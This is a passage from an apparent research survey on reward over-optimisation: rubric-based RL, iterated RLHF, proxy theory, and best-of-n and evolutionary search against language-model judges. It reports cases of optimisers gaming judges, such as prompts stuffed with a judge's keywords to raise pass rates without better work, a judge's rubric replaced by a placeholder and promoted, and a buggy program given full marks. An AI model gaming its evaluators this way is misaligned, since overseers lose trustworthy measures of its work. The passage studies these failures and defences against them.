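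Repairing criteria in advance can fix only the exploits the attacker finds, and a policy in training may find others. RubricArmor also counts an attack as successful only if the answer gets full marks, whereas GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average. An answer that satisfies nine criteria out of ten but misses the one that matters wouldn't count as a successful attack, yet it could be the best-rewarded answer in its group. RubricArmor's reward is the share of criteria satisfied, so meeting easy criteria can still make up for missing an important one.

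Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the two kinds of repair as complementary, which is plausible because one can catch exploits that the other misses. They did not compare their repaired rubrics with criteria that change during training or test the two together.

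## Updating the proxy with fresh information about the true objective

The attackers and criteria writers in the previous sections can find only the faults that a language model recognises, whereas judgements from outside the system can correct errors that no model inside it notices. The theory is also more encouraging here, since well-chosen updates keep improving true quality in at least one theoretical model where every fixed proxy eventually does harm.

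### Why a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. The proxy covers only some of them, because nobody can list or measure them all. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, raising one means lowering another.

If the optimiser settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. A second theorem shows that true utility eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss then occurs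 whichever attributes the designers choose for the proxy and however the optimiser works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers reward revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the optimiser takes resources equally from diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits.

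| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss is limited in this example because pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources when the limit applies to the attributes' squares. Rubrics are probably closer to this example than to the theorem's worst case. The theorem assumes a proxy that keeps rising with each rewarded attribute, whereas a yes-or-no criterion adds no more reward once an answer meets it. But the same kind of trade occurs in rubric training, where Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy became more complete and much less concise.

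### What a good update requires

In the interactive version of the model, the designers look at the current state at regular intervals and can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, the best gain they can guarantee is zero, by switching it off immediately. If they leave it running, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible rise in revenue before they can react.

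Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only as far as it must to raise the rewarded ones. The designers then choose attributes by their sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, C is resource use and sᵢ is the attribute's level. In the example, sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), so it is highest for the scarcest attributes. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two. By the main theorem, if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and values them as the designers do, then any efficient rise in the proxy also raises utility, provided the state stays close enough to the current one. If the designers update the proxy each time before the optimiser leaves that region, every step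 raises utility.

The guarantee no longer holds when too many attributes tie for most sensitive. If the optimiser takes resources only from diversity, then revenue, engagement and diversity all reach 4.12 while well-being stays at 7. Utility is then 19.4, and no choice of two attributes is guaranteed to raise it further.

Reaching the maximum requires the stronger assumption that the optimiser leaves attributes missing from the proxy unchanged. The designers can then pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. Rewarding revenue and diversity moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each, which raises utility from 16 to 18. Rewarding engagement and well-being next brings all four attributes to 5 and utility to 20.

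A badly chosen update undoes this progress. Suppose the original proxy has raised revenue and engagement to 3 each, leaving diversity and well-being at 6.4 each and utility at 18.8. The designers then reward diversity and well-being instead. When these reach 6.8 each, the new proxy has risen from 12.8 to 13.6, but revenue and engagement have dropped to 1.9 each and utility to 17.5. Smaller steps would not have helped, because even at the start, each unit gained in diversity or well-being lowers revenue or engagement by about two units.

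Changing the criteria at every step of training meets the condition on step size about as well as any method could. The other conditions are harder to meet. Policies in training often lose quality without gaining score, for example by becoming repetitive. Someone also has to know which qualities are scarce now, including those the designers left out because they were hard to measure. Rezaei and colleagues' bound on the error of an incomplete rubric has a similar weakness, since it shrinks only if the new criterion belongs to the true objective.

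Some systems may even discard the criterion they most need. If every answer has lost a particular quality, all the answers score the same on the criterion for it, so DR Tulu drops that criterion. GRPO could not have learned from it in that group anyway.

### Four rounds of new labels

Iterated RLHF supplies such outside information, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems that have used it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured how far iterated RLHF prevents over-optimisation. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. A new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from those choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. There were four rounds,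 with eight random seeds for almost every setting.

In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. This held even when each proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first proxy had just as many, so the improvement came from where the comparisons were collected, not how many there were.

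Training the proxy on the comparisons from every round worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, that proxy had four times as much data as one trained on a single round. No run collected all 4,000 comparisons from the starting model, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from fresh data and how much from more data. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did little better than using the newest model alone, though it helped more when the proxies had 160 million parameters.

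Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains faded after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. The experimenters also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

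Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, but a system that changes its criteria at every step keeps training the same policy. The closest match in the study continued each round from the previous policy, and it did worst. It over-optimised again in the second round, and in the third and fourth its average gold score never rose above zero. The experimenters attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves few differences for later rewards to act on. Starting each round partway between the last starting point and the last trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs that had over-optimised badly.

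This is weaker evidence against frequent updates than it may seem, because each round lasted 6,000 steps and the damage was done before any new labels arrived. Refitting more often might have caught it earlier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model should ideally be retrained after every policy update, because each update changes the answers it scores. That would take too much computation, so the paper's method retrains in stages and gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. This makes better use of existing labels but doesn't add new ones.

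The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree with one another and with themselves.

New labels may also reveal little about the fault that matters. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), RLHF amplified a bias until almost every answer showed it. The experimenters sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and retrained the reward model on the old and new rankings together. Over several rounds, this suppressed the bias, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

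In most of the new pairs, both answers had the bias, so comparing them gave no evidence for or against it. The new pairs diluted the old data's preference for the bias but didn't train the reward model to penalise it. Adding answers from an earlier policy would probably restore the contrast between answers with and without the bias, much as the control answers do in Rezaei and colleagues' method.

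### What a criteria writer cannot add

Suppose a clinic wants its chatbot to give short answers, but nobody has told the criteria writer. Given what the writer has learned, the clinic is equally likely to want short or thorough answers, and the writer tends to write rubrics that favour thoroughness. Writing more rubrics would not make them a better guide to what the clinic wants. One employee who reports the clinic's preference correctly 80% of the time would be more useful. A majority of three such employees would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

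Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, provide the mathematics behind this. The designers have a true reward function r\*, and they convey something about it in a message M of k bits. The system builds its proxy r̂ from the message:

r\* → M → r̂, and therefore I(r\*; r̂) ≤ k

The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy reveals about the true reward. The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot increase what it reveals about its source.

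Marklund and colleagues apply this to a proxy that designers specify once, before optimisation, but the reasoning extends to rubrics that change during training. Each new rubric depends on the criteria writer, its instructions, chance and the policy's latest answers. Those answers depend on earlier scores from the same judge and writer. If no new information enters from outside, the whole sequence of rubrics contains no more information about the true objective than the system had at the start.

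Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the information that safe optimisation requires:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(v‖u) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward, u is slightly above the average reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest probability a very capable optimiser can give any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities v and u. With invented values of v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

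The theorem assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. This makes the requirement much too pessimistic for text, where a lesson about one answer usually applies to similar ones. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes, but none between groups. The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation. Marklund and colleagues show that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if optimisation is weak enough. They suggest that continual feedback from the designers could reduce the burden of specifying everything in advance, but leave analysing this to future work.

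The limit applies to everything the model has learned, and the first rubric expresses only a tiny part of that. A language model trained on medical guidelines, patients' complaints and editors' advice on padding may still not forbid a stock opening until one appears in most of the answers. A second rubric written from new outputs can therefore add relevant knowledge that the first one left out. This is consistent with the broader coverage that Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues achieved, and with Karkehabadi and colleagues' finding that searching contracts provision by provision recovers criteria that repeating the same search does not.

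That supply excludes information that never reached the model, such as a clinic's unwritten policy or how patients reacted to last week's advice. It also fails where the model has learned something false. Correcting the rubric that deducted points for listing the signs of a narrowed airway required an objection from somebody who knew better, rather than a new output. New answers could even make such an error worse, because the rubric's writer would find more places to apply it.

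### Fitting criteria to known outcomes

RubricForge supplies outside information once. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for judging AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of its tests is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the final database is correct. The judge often can't run such a check in live use, so it has to rely on the record of what the agent did.

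RubricForge starts with a generic rubric and has the judge apply it to records with known outcomes. A model then reads the records the judge got wrong, along with the correct outcomes, and revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision that does best on a separate set of labelled records and freezes it. On τ-bench, it used 85 records for revision and 26 for selection.

On 62 new records, the fitted rubric gave 48 correct verdicts and the generic one 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Both passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. The improvement came entirely from the 52 failed attempts, where wrong passes dropped from 9 to 6. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. In one of the three corrected cases, the generic rubric had passed an agent's polished final message telling the customer that the booking had succeeded, although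 the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount.

In a second test, where agents shopped online, the fitted rubric ranked outcomes slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones. Wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

Without labels, the method falls back on its generic rubric. The labels clearly directed the revisions by showing which advice this judge needed, but they may have supplied little that the model didn't already know. Most language models, if asked, could suggest checking that the tool call succeeded. The frozen rubric is also a fixed proxy like any other, and the agents never trained against it, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would survive optimisation.

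In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the average human rating after every turn it scored. They were studying what they call judge drift, a decline in a judge's agreement with people because the material it scores changes. Their data were 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge scored streams of 500 turns, and the system revised the judge's prompt at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the experimenters abruptly changed the mix of ratings in the stream.

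The table shows the percentage by which the revisions reduced the judge's average error, compared with leaving its first prompt unchanged. The figures are medians of three runs on streams in which low ratings came first.

| Judge and what the system revised | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
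| GPT-5.4-nano, instructions and examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 4, rubric | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

Rewriting the rubric worked very well before the change but then did worse than no revision at all. The new rubrics had probably become specialised to the ratings they were fitted to, although Kleinkop and colleagues caution that they did not establish this. Each revision was based on the newest ratings, with the previous batch used only to check candidates and older ratings dropped, which may have made the specialisation worse. In iterated RLHF, keeping the older comparisons worked better than relying on only the latest ones. Across all the streams, each of the 12 combinations of judge and method beat the unchanged prompt by the end, but most did not regain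 their earlier advantage.

The timing of revisions also mattered. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4-nano, the system revised the rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 points. This lowered the overall error to 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. This trigger works only with a steady supply of human ratings, but in live use those ratings would be sparse, late and sometimes wrong.

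Training a policy would probably be a harder test. The shopping conversations changed in a way unrelated to the judge's weaknesses, but a policy in training moves towards the answers its judge overrates, which is where the judge most needs correcting.

### A fresh sample from the same source

Statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse test data. Analysts often set aside some data, called a holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. If they keep adjusting the analysis after each check, their conclusions gradually fit chance patterns in the holdout set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites data-science competitions on Kaggle as evidence. Entrants repeatedly submit models for scoring on one hidden test set, and the organisers then score the best entries on a second, unused set. Comparing the two scores often reveals substantial overfitting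 to the first set.

Suppose a thousand programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will get about 66 right by luck, so on 100 fresh questions it will get only about 50. Fresh data remove this inflation in the score completely, but they are expensive.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a way to reuse one holdout set safely. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the method works partly by returning only a noisy estimate of how well a hypothesis fits, so each check reveals less about the data. The method can handle on the order of n² tests with a set of n items. *The Generic Holdout* goes further and reveals only whether a hypothesis passed.

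Regenerating a rubric resembles drawing a fresh holdout set. It keeps the policy from exploiting the quirks of one list of criteria for long, and those quirks are part of the fresh error. The comparison also suggests that coarser scores might make the policy fit those quirks more slowly, although none of these papers tests that on a judge.

A fresh holdout set helps only if its answers come from a source that doesn't repeat the old errors. Suppose the answer key for the yes-or-no questions is wrong about everything to do with infants. A program that has learned the key's mistakes will do well on every new set of questions marked with the same key, and its stable score will make it look as if it has learned the subject. Likewise, a new rubric from the same criteria writer, applied by the same judge, will carry over any consistent errors that the writer and judge make.

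New human judgements replace the key, so they can reduce errors that regeneration leaves in place. They also introduce the labellers' own errors. If the labellers prefer confident answers whether or not the advice is sound, collecting more of their labels will measure that preference more precisely.

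## Best-of-n and evolutionary search against a judge

Best-of-n selection and evolutionary search don't change the model's weights, so they don't train a policy to score well with the judge. Both can still select an answer, prompt or program that the judge overrates.

### Why the winner is overrated

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated how large this effect should be. When a search picks the best-scoring of several candidates, the winner's measured lead over the group's average exceeds its true lead by an expected

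(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, the same ratio as in Gao and colleagues' formula for selection under noise. κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, which is 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Then σ is 2.24 and h² is 0.2. On average, the top-scoring of four candidates scores 2.3 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.5 points above. With sixteen candidates, these figures are 4.0 and 0.8.

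Many search loops replace the current version whenever a new one scores higher, which adds a second bias. If a change makes a program worse by one standard deviation of the noise, the new version will still score higher 16% of the time. In those cases its measured score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so the change appears to improve the program by about half a standard deviation.

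Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers, such as sorting questions into categories. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed changes were improvements, depending on the setting. Each loop reused one small set of questions to choose between versions, and Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 others. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its true accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On two tasks, loops with 16 questions started from an instruction that was already good. Over four runs of each task, the score rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and stayed the same on the other.

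A program marked these answers, so the errors came mainly from having too few questions, and using more questions reduced them. A language-model judge adds errors that remain however many questions are used.

### Choosing between answers to one prompt

A judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer to a prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. Some prompts lead to better answers than others whichever model responds, and a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference scores even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best.

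Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, partly because two-thirds of the pairs of answers received identical scores. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately with the same amount of computation.

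New criteria could also break ties, but only some ways of breaking them help. When Landesberg adjusted the scores for answer length, many ties disappeared and the chosen answers captured 2.6 percentage points more of the possible gain on average. But where the judge preferred one answer, its preference agreed with the reference 3.7 points less often. Criteria chosen because they separate the current answers, as in DR Tulu, also risk breaking ties while making the judge's preferences less accurate.

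The share of the possible gain depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 18.6% to 69.4% across five judges. The reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality, and the study covers a single round of selection rather than a search that repeats it.

More candidates also give the judge more opportunities to overrate one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found that the judges were less accurate at picking out a verified answer when it was grouped with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it was paired with one. A drop is expected, since a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best answer over six alternatives only 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

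### A bug that earned full marks

The clearest test of repeated selection against a judge uses code, because hidden tests can check whether a program works. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small Python tasks. Each search ran for twelve rounds of eight candidates. Half of each candidate's score came from tests visible to the search, and half came from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard configuration from a widely used software package. The two highest-scoring candidates seeded the next round. Separate hidden tests, which never influenced the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

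One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, although they don't touch. No visible test exposed this error. The judge's explanation correctly described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for full marks.

Gozel then tried a defence called commit-first judging. The judge solves the task before seeing any candidate, and the system scores candidates by how well they match that solution.

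| Task and type of judging | Overrated candidates out of 96, two runs | Share of hidden tests passed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges, ordinary | 90 and 93 | 0.67 in both runs |
| Merging ranges, commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Reading durations, ordinary | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Reading durations, commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.96 in one run, 0.67 in the other |

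The defence worked perfectly on the first task but made results worse on the second. There, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed durations and scored 0.67 on the hidden tests. In one run, the search settled on programs with exactly the same hidden-test score, while the evaluator gave them 0.99.

Asking each judge to solve the tasks beforehand gave a good indication of where it could be trusted. In three attempts, Opus 4.8 solved the range task once and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As an ordinary judge, Haiku overrated only 4 of 96 candidates. Neither model solved the duration task in any attempt.

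The experiment is small. On the other two tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. The gap on the range task appeared in the first round. The search therefore kept a mistake that the generator was already making, so we learn little about whether longer searches discover new ones.

### Prompts that match the judge's vocabulary

A search can also find a weakness in a judge that nobody has pointed out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several cases from systems that rewrite prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a fault matched a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no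 better at identifying faults.

In another case, the optimiser was supposed to improve a judge of code quality but replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s happened to be closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder as the best version.

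The six rounds of attempts to improve the code judge covered only 54 software projects. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference ratings on 25 of them. Rounds two to five tightened the definitions, asked for step-by-step checks, and capped the score for faults the judge had underrated, such as memory leaks. In those rounds, the judge matched 23 to 25. In round six, it had to write its reasons before its score, and it matched 28.

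A gain of three projects is weak evidence that the order of the output matters. In addition, the reference ratings for 39 of the projects came from a model that had been adjusted to agree with engineers. Similar accuracy in the middle rounds also doesn't prove that the judge was wrong about the same projects each time.

### When purely judged search works

*Evolution without an Oracle* reports more encouraging results for judged evolution. Zhao and colleagues found that, on a software development benchmark, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the first generation to 61.9% after three rounds of evolution. On difficult instructions, 95% of evolved answers met every constraint, compared with 72% of single attempts by the model that wrote the candidates.

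These gains have little independent support. On two of the four benchmarks, the judge agent that guides the search also gave the final scores. One of them measured general abilities, where the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. The other measured how closely charts matched a reference image, so the judge at least had something fixed to compare them with. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a separate grader for the other two benchmarks. In software development, the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82% during evolution. The drop is probably one task, but it means the improvement came entirely from partial solutions.

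They also added noise to the charts and found that the judge's scores stayed stable, but a judge with a consistent bias would pass this test too.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of check missing there. Its system searches for a good prompt by having Llama 3.3 compare the outputs of two prompts at a time, without access to correct answers. It concentrates its comparisons on the prompts most likely to be best and creates new variants of the current leader. As the check, the researchers then measured the winning prompt's accuracy on test questions with known answers.

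The judged search had the best accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks among methods that used no correct answers. On a task about working out who is lying, its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 76.6% without a special prompt. But on two tasks, the chosen prompt did worse than no prompt.

As in Gozel's experiment, the judge's ability to solve the task was a useful guide to whether its choices were safe. When two prompts led to different answers on the lying task, Llama 3.3 preferred the correct one 85% of the time. On a geometry task it did so only 59% of the time, and the search chose a prompt 11.4 points less accurate than the one it would have chosen using the correct answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 87% of the time on the geometry task, and using it as the judge led to better prompts. Search guided only by a judge can therefore produce real gains, at least over 30 rounds and with a judge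 that is mostly right.

### Making survivors pass a new metric

Changing the metric between rounds should remove candidates that passed an earlier metric by luck. Suppose a search produces 100 good candidates and 900 flawed ones, and each metric passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the flawed ones. After one metric, 90 good and 180 flawed candidates remain. If candidates must pass five metrics with independent errors, about 59 good ones and probably no flawed ones remain.

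Now suppose that 90 of the flawed candidates have a feature that the judge approves under any criteria, and that the other 810 each have a one-in-nine chance of passing each metric. A single metric again leaves 180 flawed candidates. But after five metrics, all 90 remain and outnumber the 59 remaining good candidates. More rounds make this worse, because each one removes some good candidates by chance but none of the 90. Regenerating the metric removes the flawed candidates that passed by chance, so almost every flawed survivor benefits from an error that all the metrics share.

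A benchmark in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) contains both kinds of error. Its task is to schedule database transactions, and the evaluator draws a new random workload every time it scores a program. A program can be lucky with its workload, so the experimenters scored the best programs again on new draws. But the evaluator never checks that a schedule covers the whole workload, so a program can gain an unfair advantage on any draw by scheduling only part of the workload.

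Gozel's results suggest a similar division, although no run tested it. New random inputs for the visible tests would have exposed the faulty merging of ranges almost immediately, as they did in the hidden tests, because the expected results come from a correct solution. Rewording the judge's rubric would probably not have helped, since the judge had interpreted the faulty line accurately and accepted it as correct.

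Redrawing the judge's own solution in commit-first judging might help on the range task, which Opus 4.8 solved in one of three attempts. New attempts would sometimes produce a correct solution to compare with, but they would often be wrong, and a majority vote could favour the bug. On the duration task, where all three attempts failed, redrawing would probably have repeated the error.

### What happens to the current best candidate

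Regeneration also changes how a search treats its current best candidate. With a fixed set of questions, a candidate that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. They suggest that it may protect the search from accepting harmful changes, though perhaps it also keeps a mediocre candidate in place.

If the search draws new questions each time and scores the current candidate again, that barrier disappears. Hu and Tang prove that this can lead to steady decline. Suppose every proposed change makes the program 1 point worse, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the search tests one change per generation. The search accepts 16% of the changes and loses about 3 points on average over 20 generations, although every accepted change looked like an improvement. The proof assumes that all proposals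 are equally harmful. Real proposals vary, but in the experiments, most proposals after the first rewrite were harmful.

A search could avoid the decline by averaging each candidate's results over all the metrics used so far. As with random subsets of a rubric, that average approaches a fixed metric, which includes any error the individual metrics share.

Hu and Tang tried drawing new questions in every generation in one setting with three runs, and the final gain was no higher. They tested a related method more thoroughly, in 32 pairs of runs with 16 questions. The search chose the best candidate on one half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. This ended 1.6 points below accepting the highest scorer, a difference that could be due to chance. The second test rejects some real improvements along with the flukes, and each half contains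 only eight questions, so both decisions are noisy. These experiments involved no judge, so they show only that drawing new questions does not automatically help, even when every error is a sampling error.

### Searches that replace their evaluator

Nobody appears to have changed a judge's criteria at every step of a search and then checked the result against a fixed hidden measure. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system keeps a tree of versions of an agent's code and adds branches by picking a promising version and having a model edit it. The search runs in stages, and one evaluator scores all the work within a stage. During each stage, the system also develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known verdicts, such as accepted and rejected papers. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the stage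 only if it does better on those cases.

This gives the evaluator an outside reference. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within η of the truth, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate on the fixed cases than the evaluator it replaces. The guarantee covers only those cases, not the new kinds of work that the agents produce as they adapt to the evaluator.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the system combined ordinary tests with an evolving code reviewer. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the reviewer. The improvement is real, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from replacing the reviewer and how much from having one at all. Developing the programmer and the reviewer together may also have helped directly, because 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both used.

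The scientific paper-writing task had no hidden measure. A panel of four model reviewers, one of which came from the evolving search, accepted 38.8% of the papers from that search and 21.8% of those from a search with a fixed reviewer at a similar cost. The strictest reviewer accepted 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, and no human reviewers read the papers. For mathematical proofs, a longer search reached an average grade of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing system designed by hand. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the search averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08.

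The paper-writing experiment also shows how a search can correct a known bias. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and was still right on 80% of the papers with known verdicts. However, this method treats every collected paper as a mistake, so a reviewer could do well by recognising machine-written text rather than by finding weak research.

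In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the task instead of the judge. The search designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and later stages put larger and larger obstacles in its way. The hidden measure was how well the robot learned to jump from the rewards. All five searches with changing tasks produced a jumping robot, with an average score of 0.365, compared with three of five searches with a fixed task, which averaged 0.306 across all five. With only five searches each, the difference could be chance, but it is some evidence that a changing metric can lead to more general solutions when a simulator does the scoring instead of a judge.

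Other systems change their criteria more often but offer less evidence about over-optimisation. After each iteration, *Elmes* (2026) revises the prompt that generates educational questions and answers, along with the descriptions of the scoring criteria. It goes back to an earlier version if the average score falls. Since the revised criteria affect that average, more lenient criteria could raise it even if the material hasn't improved, so the system rescores a frozen set of examples to detect this. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes two systems that write new criteria even more often. Co-ReAct writes a rubric before each action an agent takes, and DuMate writes one at each stage of assembling a research report. Both use the criteria to guide the next step rather than to prevent a search from exploiting a fixed score.

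*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolves game-playing programs together with the tests used to judge them. It traces this idea to work from 1990 and mentions a known danger called cyclic dominance. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a search that tests only against the latest opponent can keep returning to the same strategies while winning every time. A search with changing criteria could also cycle if it drops old criteria once candidates satisfy them, as DR Tulu and Dynalize do.

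As with a trained criteria writer, the basis for choosing an evaluator probably matters more than how often the evaluator changes. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes programs that predict which candidates are worth a resource-intensive real test, and the system uses the test results to decide which programs to keep. In *MEMENTO* (2026), language models instead vote for the best evaluator before the main search, and the winner stays fixed.

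## Comparing scores when the metric keeps changing

Changing the criteria at every step has a price, because scores from different steps no longer measure the same thing. Suppose answer P scored 0.8 under yesterday's rubric and answer Q scores 0.7 under today's. The search knows only these two scores, but scoring both answers on both rubrics might give this:

| Answer | Yesterday's rubric | Today's rubric |
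|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Q is better under either rubric, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate so far keeps P. Over many steps, the search favours whichever candidate was scored under the most lenient rubric. If 20 equally good candidates are each scored under a different rubric, and the rubrics' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score is about 0.09 too high on average.

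In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a shift of this kind while training a model to write video scripts. Their system replaces a criterion only after all eight scripts for a prompt have earned full marks on it. In the most successful version, the same scripts averaged only 0.82 on the replacement criteria. Tests of people have the same problem. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that repeated tests need new questions, and that equal scores on different questions can reflect different levels of ability.

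GRPO avoids much of this problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt, scored on the same criteria. The problem arises when a system compares scores across steps, for example to keep the best candidate, choose a checkpoint or plot progress.

### Three repairs and their cost

Gozel's search produced eight new candidates per round and kept two survivors. Scoring only the new candidates takes eight judge calls per round.

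| Repair | Judge calls per round |
|---|---|
| Rescore the two survivors on the new rubric | 10 |
| Compare every pair among the ten candidates | 45 |
| Add a fixed core of criteria, checked in the same call | 8, each longer |
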